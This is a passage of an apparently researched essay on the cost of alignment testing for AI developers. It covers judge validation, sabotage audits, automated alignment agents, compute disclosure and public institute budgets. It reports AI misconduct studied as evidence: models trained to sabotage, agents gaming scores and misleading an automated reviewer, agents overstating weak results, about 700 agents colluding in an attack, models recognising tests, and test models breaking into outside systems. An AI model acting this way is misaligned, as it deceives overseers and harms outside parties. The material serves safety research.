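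Automated scenarios can also look artificial. Anthropic found that Petri's simulated users wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people did, and some scenarios were dated before the target model's training ended. Such clues help a model recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic says current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so people still have to supply the ideas and correct the results.

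### Checking the graders

Automated grading saves labour only if testers can trust the grades. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores agreed best with the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.74 to 0.93.

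That is close to the best a judge of this kind could achieve, because in early experiments with Petri, a judge's two sets of scores for the same transcripts had an agreement of only 0.75 to 0.85. But Gupta and colleagues had adjusted their instructions to correct mistakes made by the two Claude models, which put other judges at a disadvantage.

A high correlation also does not show how many serious failures the judge misses. Measuring that requires transcripts already known to contain misconduct. By the rule of three, if a judge catches all of 60 such transcripts, a tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar cases. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the judge would have to catch all of about 300.

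Known failures are expensive to collect when misconduct is rare. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 transcripts to find 60 bad ones. At the first section's figure of $50 per transcript, this would cost $3 million. Writing misconduct into transcripts would be far cheaper. If each took an hour at $100, 60 would cost $6,000 and 300 would cost $30,000. But testing the judge on these transcripts shows only whether it catches the kinds of misconduct the testers thought to include.

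Once testers know how many failures a judge misses, they can make up for random misses with extra runs, but extra runs don't help if the judge consistently misses one kind of deception.

Consistent mistakes are most worrying when the judge resembles the model under test, because similar training may cause both to miss the same problems. In Petri's trials, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. METR had a related problem during the Hugging Face investigation, when GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading.

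Testers can reduce the risk by using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did with Petri. That multiplies the cost of grading, and the judges may still make some of the same mistakes.

### Two hours with the highest-scoring transcripts

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a whole audit, including a researcher's interpretation of the results. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or giving unhelpful answers. Two other versions were harmless. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts with the settings Anthropic uses before a release, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which models had been trained to sabotage.

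The researcher classified all five correctly. At TasteVal's wage, the two hours would cost $238. Reading 2,100 transcripts at half an hour each would take 1,050 hours and cost about $125,000. This result is among the best evidence that automation makes alignment evidence cheaper, because the task resembled a real audit and the organisers knew the right answers.

On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually scored individual transcripts correctly, but lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of them into averages and a summary. The researcher found the other two by opening the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour.

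The saboteurs were easier to catch than a careful adversary would be, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". But the test was harder than a normal audit in one way, because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. Compared with the released Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out on average scores alone.

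Sheshadri and colleagues object more generally that planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop during ordinary training, because training a model to have one narrow behaviour may leave traces. Automated auditors have found natural flaws too. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found several behaviours that the company reported for Claude 4. These discoveries show that the method works outside auditing games, but not how many natural flaws it missed.

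### Agents that fix alignment failures

Other agents try to correct a model's behaviour. The one introduced in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reduces known failures such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examines whether models can help align their successors. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a stronger model with a weaker one and closed 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for human researchers. Their 800 hours of work cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

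A later study covers a wider range of problems. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and they later narrowed its title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
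- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single Nvidia H200 chip, and shared their results. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

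**share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)**

For example, raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the best methods improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also improved results on almost all of the Petri audits. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

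An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours each would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours. Trying 150 methods would also take about 75 hours on the chip, or $150 at a hypothetical $2 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this comparison as fair, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so luck inflated it. If random error had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score among 150 equally good methods would be about five points too high on average.

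These results concern the cost of fixing a known failure, and are much weaker evidence about the cost of showing that no failures remain. The agents could work cheaply because people had already chosen and validated the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to improve against when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. They did not test whether the fixes survive further reinforcement learning.

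Fixing a failure can make existing evidence less useful. In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours and raised its alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agent had chosen its methods by their Petri scores, so the final Petri score was not an independent check. A developer who used this approach would need new tests to learn whether the model had improved more broadly.

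A monitor also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. The agents, the reviewer and the model that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the true rate could be higher if that model fails to recognize some kinds of cheating.

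Longer tasks would weaken the cost advantage. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only during agentic tasks that last days. If testing each method took three days, five agents would need 90 days to test 150 methods, unless they found a shorter test that predicted the result.

### Research without an automatic score

Much alignment research has no benchmark for checking whether the work is right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of work using two unpublished papers. They gave agents the central question of each paper, six days and $3,000 in model credits, then asked the papers' original authors to review what the agents produced.

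The agents, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. An agent that did this in an alignment audit might report that a model had no hidden goals after running tests too small to find any.

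AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms while the agents were working, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A second experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had similar results.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the work they were judging. Kirgis and colleagues could not easily add more papers because each review took an expert days. Two eight-hour days of review at TasteVal's wage would cost about $1,900. That is more than either agent run cost, since each used less than half of its $3,000 budget.

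The experts at least noticed that the work was poor, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more concerned about errors that neither people nor agents notice. They argue that many alignment research tasks have no clear standard of success, so a convincing safety assessment could contain a critical mistake even if no AI system was trying to sabotage it. The developer would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues reply that research on the failures they chose is safer to automate because methods are tested against benchmarks fixed in advance, but this reply does not cover the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most.

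The computer scientist Boaz Barak rejects the stronger claim that today's models are aligned well enough for developers to hand alignment research over to them. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on his blog Windows on Theory, he agrees that models are becoming better aligned, but says that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes and that problems such as dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved. He doubts that one clever idea will be enough, and expects progress to take many rounds of experiments, in which AI can help, while developers keep using models for riskier work.

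Barak supports using models to monitor other models, which he says works because there has been no very significant scheming or collusion among them. He warns that if models became schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. He wrote this in March, four months before about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. That incident makes it less safe to assume that models won't collude, though it doesn't show that a monitor would protect another model.

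### When automation lowers the bill

Automated grading adds three terms to the cost formula from the first section:

**total cost = F + V + N × (T × p + g + r × h × w)**

V is the cost of validating the grader, g is the cost of grading one run, and r is the share of runs that people still review. In the first section's example, the test cost $200,000 to build, and each run cost $20 in computing and $50 in labour. If a grader reads each run for another $20 and people review only 5% of runs, the cost per run falls from $70 to $42.50.

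The table compares human review with two ways of validating the grader. The $30,000 option uses 300 transcripts with planted misconduct, and the $3 million option uses 60 natural failures found by reading.

| Number of runs | People review every run | Grader validated for $30,000 | Grader validated for $3 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | $270,000 | $272,500 | $3.2 million |
| 10,000 | $900,000 | $655,000 | $3.6 million |
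| 300,000 | $21.2 million | $13 million | $16 million |

Automation starts to save money at about 1,100 runs with the cheaper validation and at about 109,000 with the more expensive one. The grader also reads the whole transcript, which a person can't do in half an hour, so the automated test may provide better evidence even where it costs slightly more.

A panel of five judges would cost $100 per run at the same token price, more than the human review it replaces. Models at a tenth of the price would cut this to $10, and inference prices for a given level of ability have been falling. But cheaper models may be worse at recognising subtle misconduct, and each would need its own validation.

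Automation can also reduce the cost of building a test. If tools like Petri cut that cost, F, from $200,000 to $50,000, the 1,000-run test with the cheaper validation would cost $122,500, less than half as much as the manual version. The saving is largest for developers who want to explore many possible problems quickly and can accept some false alarms.

Developers have to repeat some of the validation when the grader changes or a new model misbehaves in unfamiliar ways. With a new model every four weeks, revalidating the grader each time for $30,000 would cost about $390,000 a year. A developer can afford that, but it covers only misconduct that people have already imagined. Checking a grader against natural failures costs 100 times as much in this example, and more as the failures become rarer.

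## What developers spend on training and what they disclose about assurance

Whether the sums in the preceding sections are large depends on a developer's other spending. Private companies rarely publish these figures, but a company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe its finances in a prospectus. Anthropic, a frontier developer, filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later.

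### Where Anthropic's computing money went

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates how much of this went into developing models by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost.

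| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last row grew about fivefold in a year and came to two thirds of the total. It includes Anthropic's own use of Claude as well as R&D compute. The company uses a single pool of chips for all its work and does not disclose how it decides the split.

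Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025, based on press reports that predate the filing, gives a rough check. It put Anthropic's R&D compute at $4.1 billion and its inference at $2.7 billion. Together these fall about 7% short of the $7.33 billion that the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) gives for the year, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion. If $4.1 billion is right, Anthropic's R&D compute cost about $1.2 billion, $2.9 billion and $5.9 billion in three successive half-years, roughly doubling every six months. That rate is approximate because the figures come from different methods.

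The cost of individual training runs has also grown, though more slowly. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. A company's R&D compute can grow faster than that if the company also trains more models and runs more experiments.

In the earlier worked example, a test whose tasks lengthened to match the newest model cost 3.3 to 8 times as much after a year. Fivefold growth in R&D compute is within that range, so a company in Anthropic's position could have roughly kept up with the computing cost of such tests by spending a constant share of its R&D compute on them.

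Spending then rose faster still. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. That leaves about $9.9 billion for July to September, more than in the previous six months combined. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter, and that it went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million.

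Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill, on capacity under short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it books for several years. A safety team that needs extra runs at short notice may face the same higher price. Anthropic buys short-term capacity when demand exceeds its supply, so the share of computing spending that goes to R&D may have fallen in the third quarter. The half-year estimate of $5.93 billion is therefore a safer basis for comparison.

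### The part that goes to final training runs

To compare the cost of testing with the cost of training particular models, a developer needs to know how much of its R&D compute goes to final runs. Besides the estimate for OpenAI, Denain and Wu studied two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in January 2026. The companies did not say what each final run had cost, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the number of operations:

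**cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. For example, a hypothetical training run of 10²⁵ operations, on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 25% utilisation, would take about 11.2 million chip-hours and cost $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu considered utilisation of about 15% to 35% and prices of about $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Across those ranges, the same run would cost between $12 million and $56 million.

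By this method, final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. Without MiniMax's Hailuo family of models, its share falls to 12.2%. Three companies are too few to test Denain and Wu's expectation that companies behind the frontier might spend less on experiments because they can copy what worked for others.

If final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of Anthropic's spending on R&D compute, they cost roughly $570 million to $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Spending 1% of the R&D compute budget on tests would then equal 4% to 10% of the cost of those runs.

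### What Anthropic discloses about safety

Investors learn far less about assurance spending. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that the draft prospectus circulating in September gave no figure for safety research. Tom's Hardware reported that the three main costs in the public version are serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing. Spending on tests and the people who design them would presumably fall under R&D, where investors can't separate it from spending on making Claude more capable.

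According to The Indian Express, Anthropic told investors in the draft that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. Anthropic also described a model's potential to detect that it is being tested as a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in order to sound like a normal business to investors. If he is right, the prospectus would be a poor guide to the company's safety spending even if it included a figure.

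Anthropic's September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is a better guide. It proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. That share of the estimated $5.93 billion would be about $356 million in half a year.

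This figure is probably well above what Anthropic spends on computing for alignment evidence. Safety work can also include safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, this compute is used for monitoring. One week may also not be typical, since a team preparing for a release might run far more tests than usual.

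Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative. The company also cautioned that some safety research relies more on people than on computing, so safety research's share of all R&D spending could be higher or lower than its share of compute.

News reports also give a figure of about 12% for "AI-driven" R&D. Most describe it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety, but Mint's wording could also mean that AI-driven research used 12% of all R&D compute. The 6% figure is therefore safer to use.

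People do little of Anthropic's monitoring by hand. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent could take it, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them.

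If each of those 50 transcripts took two hours to read, the labour would cost about $12,000 a week at TasteVal's wage of $119 an hour. Spending half an hour on each of the 100,000 flagged transcripts would cost $6 million a week, or more than $300 million a year. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read about one in every 1 to 2 million.

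Staff numbers are another partial indicator of spending on assurance. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. During 2026 the company moved about 150 engineers, equal to nearly 3% of that total, to security, reliability and privacy. At TasteVal's wage, 150 people working 2,000 hours a year would cost $36 million. But most of that work protects systems and data, and only some of it would produce evidence about how a model behaves.

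Better disclosure would have to cover labour as well as compute. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that include the share of R&D spending that goes to capital and how researchers divide their time. These measures are partly meant to show whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Outsiders would still need a separate figure for assurance to work out what gathering alignment evidence costs.

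### What 1% of the research computing bill would buy

No such figure is available, but the table shows what a modest share would buy. It divides $59.3 million, which is one per cent of Anthropic's estimated spending on R&D compute for the first half of 2026, by prices from the earlier sections. For the two longest kinds of run, it uses $120 for each hour the task would take a person, which is roughly what GPT-5 cost near the limit of its ability.

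| What the money buys | Price of each | Number for $59.3 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short agent runs, at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average | $1.84 | 32 million |
| Runs of an AI research task in TasteVal | $282 | 210,000 |
| Runs of a 40-hour task | $4,800 | 12,400 |
| Runs of a 160-hour task | $19,200 | 3,100 |
| Hours of expert work | $119 | 498,000 |
| Investigations as large as METR's into the Hugging Face attack | $457,000 | 130 |
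| Cross-layer transcoders for a $100 million model | $1.6 million | 37 |

The sum would pay for a very large number of runs on short tasks. By the rule of three, 32 million runs without a failure would show that failures occur less than once in about 10 million runs, provided the runs were independent and the graders noticed every failure. Having people spend half an hour checking each run would cost $1.9 billion, 32 times the whole budget, so almost all the grading would have to be automatic.

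For very long tasks, the same sum is only just enough. If all 3,100 runs of a 160-hour task were clean, they would support a bound of about 1 in 1,000. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 10% of its R&D compute to support one claim about one model.

The money would also buy 498,000 hours of expert time, probably more than a developer could find qualified people to provide. At about 1,000 working hours per person in half a year, that is the full-time work of nearly 500 people, a number equal to almost a tenth of Anthropic's staff. By comparison, TasteVal's organisers recruited 24 experts, and Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI covered six people.

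Testing costs Anthropic more than the computing bill, because compute used for tests can't be used for customers or training. The company told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the first half of 2026, every dollar it spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.80 in revenue. If it moved $59.3 million of computing from customers to tests, it could lose about $400 million in sales. This estimate assumes that the extra capacity would sell as well as the average, which may be optimistic. If the computing came from training instead, research would slow down.

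Anthropic could still afford the 1% budget. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, it offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, about 1,000 times that budget.

A smaller developer gets much less evidence for the same share of its budget. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025. At TasteVal's price per run, 1% of that ($1.4 million) would pay for about 5,000 runs. If none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 1 in 1,700, but no money would be left to build the test or read the results. The cost of a run depends on the task and the model, so a small company with a long-running agent needs a larger share of its budget to make the same claim.

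### Promises to spend a fixed share

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and pledged 20% of the compute the company had secured by then to alignment research over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. This goal was broader than gathering evidence about alignment, but the team's plans included automated tests of whether alignment methods had worked.

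Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute. OpenAI had not published a schedule for the pledge or figures for the team's compute use, so outsiders could not check whether it had kept the pledge.

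The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured. If a developer's computing capacity doubles every year, 20% of its initial capacity is 2.5% of its capacity three years later.

Researchers outside the companies have proposed a higher share. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. The table applies several shares to Anthropic's estimated spending on R&D compute over half a year. It excludes wages, which are part of a full R&D budget.

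| Share | Amount in half a year |
|---|---:|
| 1%, as in the calculation above | $59 million |
| 6%, Anthropic's estimate for safety work in one week | $356 million |
| 20%, if OpenAI's figure applied to current compute | $1.19 billion |
| One third | $1.98 billion |

The main argument for a fixed share is that safety teams would not have to justify each experiment separately. When computing is scarce, a manager can see what a faster training run or more paying customers would bring in, but the value of a test that finds nothing is hard to show. The amount set aside would also rise automatically as training budgets grow. If the rule applied to every developer, none would lose ground to its rivals by following it. That matters to Anthropic, which, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, will not slow its development alone and wants the whole industry to move together.

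The law allows such a commitment but does not require one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Its directors can therefore spend money on evidence at the expense of profit, but they are not required to spend any particular amount.

The strongest objection is that a developer's budget doesn't determine how much evidence it needs. MiniMax and Anthropic could spend the same share of their budgets and support very different claims. A developer could also meet the target and still lack a test it needed, like the one Anthropic was missing for Opus 4.6.

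A company could also meet a target share easily through how it classifies costs. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its value as a product, so the company could count the whole cost as safety. A target based on compute favours experiments that use many chips over expert review, which uses almost none. It would also penalise efficiency, because a team that found a way to run the same tests for a tenth of the price would fall below its target until it found something else to run.

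A third of Anthropic's spending on R&D compute, $1.98 billion, is more than could be spent on expert labour. At TasteVal's wage, it would pay about 16,600 people for half a year, three times the company's staff. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted the money to support much more than evidence, including research into safer methods, so this does not count against their figure as a target for safety as a whole. But it suggests that alignment evidence alone needs a smaller share, with more of that share reserved for people.

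A requirement about results would avoid some of these problems. For example, a regulator could require a developer to show that its agent takes destructive actions without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 week-long runs, whatever that costs. This gives the developer a reason to make testing cheaper. But someone independent has to check the result, and a bound on one kind of failure doesn't limit other kinds that nobody thought to test. A required spending share is cruder, but it can pay for open-ended searches for unknown problems.

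### The cost of waiting for evidence

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic also gave up training time. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run for longer, partly because it needed more evidence of alignment. Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, according to The Indian Express, which cites the public prospectus. Anthropic's delay therefore helps show what waiting costs, but it isn't an example of a developer waiting for test results.

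Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after four of its models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the break-ins happened because the test environment allowed internet access by mistake. As a result of this mistake, the company stopped gathering some evidence for a time.

The cost of a pause depends on whether the chips are used in the meantime. Anthropic's R&D compute cost an estimated $33 million a day in the first half of 2026. If a delay left a tenth of that compute idle, about the share that final training runs used at OpenAI in 2024, two weeks would waste $46 million and 30 days would waste $98 million, considerably more than the whole 1% budget. But the waste could be close to zero, because Anthropic can give spare chips to other researchers or to customers who are waiting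 for capacity.

Delayed revenue is likely to be the larger cost. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to remain competitive. Nolan puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth at 47%, or about 14% a month. If holding back a model for a month had delayed all of that growth by a month, the quarter's revenue of $17 billion would have been about $2 billion lower. That is an upper estimate, since existing models also attract new customers. But even if the new model produced only a tenth of the growth, the loss would be $200 million, more than three times the 1% budget.

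On these figures, developers would do better to start tests early and run them alongside training, even if some of that work is wasted when the model changes. If a release is worth $50 million a week, a developer would gain by spending an extra $20 million on parallel tests that brought it forward by a week. The developer would still have to wait for some tests, since extra money can't shorten all of them.

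Releasing a model without enough evidence can also cost money. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic telling investors that it might discover new abilities only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". If withdrawing a model would cost $2 billion, a $200 million delay saves the company money on average when it lowers the chance of a withdrawal by more than ten percentage points. Including harm to other people would justify a longer delay, but the company may not have to pay for that harm, which weakens its incentive to wait.

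The need for evidence may soon rise again. Rijo reports that the November amendment adds a statement by Anthropic that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets the safeguards Anthropic requires as its models become more capable, and meeting the definition would trigger additional safety requirements.

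## What public institutes spend on testing

Developers decide how much to spend on testing their own models. Governments also pay for tests, mainly through national institutes, and can run tests that a developer would not choose to fund. Britain's AI Security Institute is the easiest of these to study because the government publishes its budget. Mint calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models.

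### The British budget

A table from DSIT (2025), the science department that ran the Institute at the time, lists £66 million for the Institute in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million a year for the next four years. Those four years make up the £240 million award from 2025 that press reports usually mention alongside an annual budget of about £66 million.

The 2025 award cut the annual budget by 9%. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations", and says it may move funds between years. Inflation of 2.5% a year would reduce the value further, so that £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56 million buys in 2026/27. Over the same period, the budget of ARIA, a government agency for ambitious research, rises from £220 million to £400 million.

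In October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the Institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the years this covers, although it spreads a smaller increase for another institute over three years. The table compares possible schedules at a rate of $1.34 to the pound, which matches Hürriyet Daily News's conversion of the new money.

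| Period or assumption | Annual budget | In dollars |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | $88 million |
| 2026/27 onwards, without the new money | £60 million | $80 million |
| New money spread over four years from April 2026 | £90 million | $121 million |
| New money spread over three years from April 2027 | £100 million | $134 million |
| New money all spent in 2027/28 | £180 million, then £60 million | $241 million, then $80 million |

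If the government spends all the new money by March 2030, the Institute will have received £426 million (about $571 million) over five years. Anthropic spent about that much on R&D compute every 17 days in the first half of 2026.

### How much of the money pays for tests

The government doesn't publish a split between testing and grants. The AI Security Institute says it can provide more than £15 million in grants. £15 million would take up 23% of the budget if it all came out of a single year's £66 million, or about 8% if it were spread over three such years.

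Some of the grant money comes from outside the Institute. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, has reached £27 million in funding and chosen its first 60 projects. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. These grants mostly support research into new methods. That research may make later tests better or cheaper, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to release.

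Salaries probably take up a smaller share of the Institute's budget than its expertise might suggest. It has more than 100 technical staff, and The Indian Express reports that employees other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Paying 100 people that maximum would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £60 million budget. The rest has to cover pensions and payroll taxes, other staff, computing, outside contractors and grants.

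Alignment is one of seven research areas that the Institute lists, along with cyber misuse, safeguards, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. If it divided £60 million equally among the seven areas, alignment would get £8.6 million, or about $11.5 million. The real figure could be quite different, partly because the same test can serve several purposes. For example, in July 2026 the Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so tests of ability also produced evidence about conduct.

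The AI Security Institute has tested at least 14 models, but does not give a total. Its list of posts names 12 that it tested between late 2024 and October 2026, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra, and developers' system cards add Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The full number is probably higher, since the Institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

These tests vary greatly in depth. The Institute spent three working days testing Claude Opus 4.6, which cost far less than its study of token budgets. That study allowed agents to use up to about 330 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, it could have cost as much as $3.3 million, or 4% of the Institute's annual budget, though many runs ended early.

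Public testers also have to pay for security. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents at the Institute took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The Institute investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, and strengthened its testing environment. In October it said that more work remained. Such security work adds to the fixed cost of every later test of dangerous abilities, whether the test concerns capability or alignment.

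### The United States and smaller institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The Indian Express. That is about an eighth of the British Institute's planned budget for 2026/27. The American figure may leave out staff or computing that other parts of the government provide.

At the earlier price of $4,800 for a 40-hour agent task, $10 million would pay for about 2,080 runs. If none failed, the rule of three would support an upper bound of about 1 in 700 on the rate of one kind of failure in one model. The British Institute's $80 million would pay for about 16,700 runs, which would support a bound of about 1 in 5,600 if none failed. Either institute would spend its whole budget on the runs, with nothing left for staff, building the test or reading the results.

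Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes. A small institute can save money by using tools that a larger one has already built. Britain's institute offers its main testing software, Inspect, for free. It has also released a program called optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Optstop is likely to save more when testing for common failures than for rare ones.

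Institutes can also divide the work. Britain and the United States jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and Britain has agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute. If two institutes each do half the runs, each gets the same statistical evidence for half the price. But both need access to the model, and they lose separately designed tests, which might reveal different failures.

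### How the starting year changes the growth rate

The Institute's predecessor, which began work in June 2023, had 14 researchers, according to a government statement recorded by Parallel Parliament. The Institute now has about seven times as many technical staff. A growth rate measured from 2022 would not be meaningful, because Britain had no such body that year.

The table compares the Institute with developers over several periods. The last two rows assume that the government spreads the new £120 million over three years from April 2027 and that a developer's spending on R&D compute doubles each year, which is slower than Anthropic's recent growth.

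| Period | British Institute | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2026 | Researchers up about 7-fold | Cost of the largest training runs up about 14-fold, at the earlier trend of 2.4-fold a year |
| 2025/26 to 2026/27 | Planned budget down 9% | Anthropic's R&D compute up about 5-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026 |
| 2026/27 to 2027/28 | Budget up 67% | R&D compute up 2-fold |
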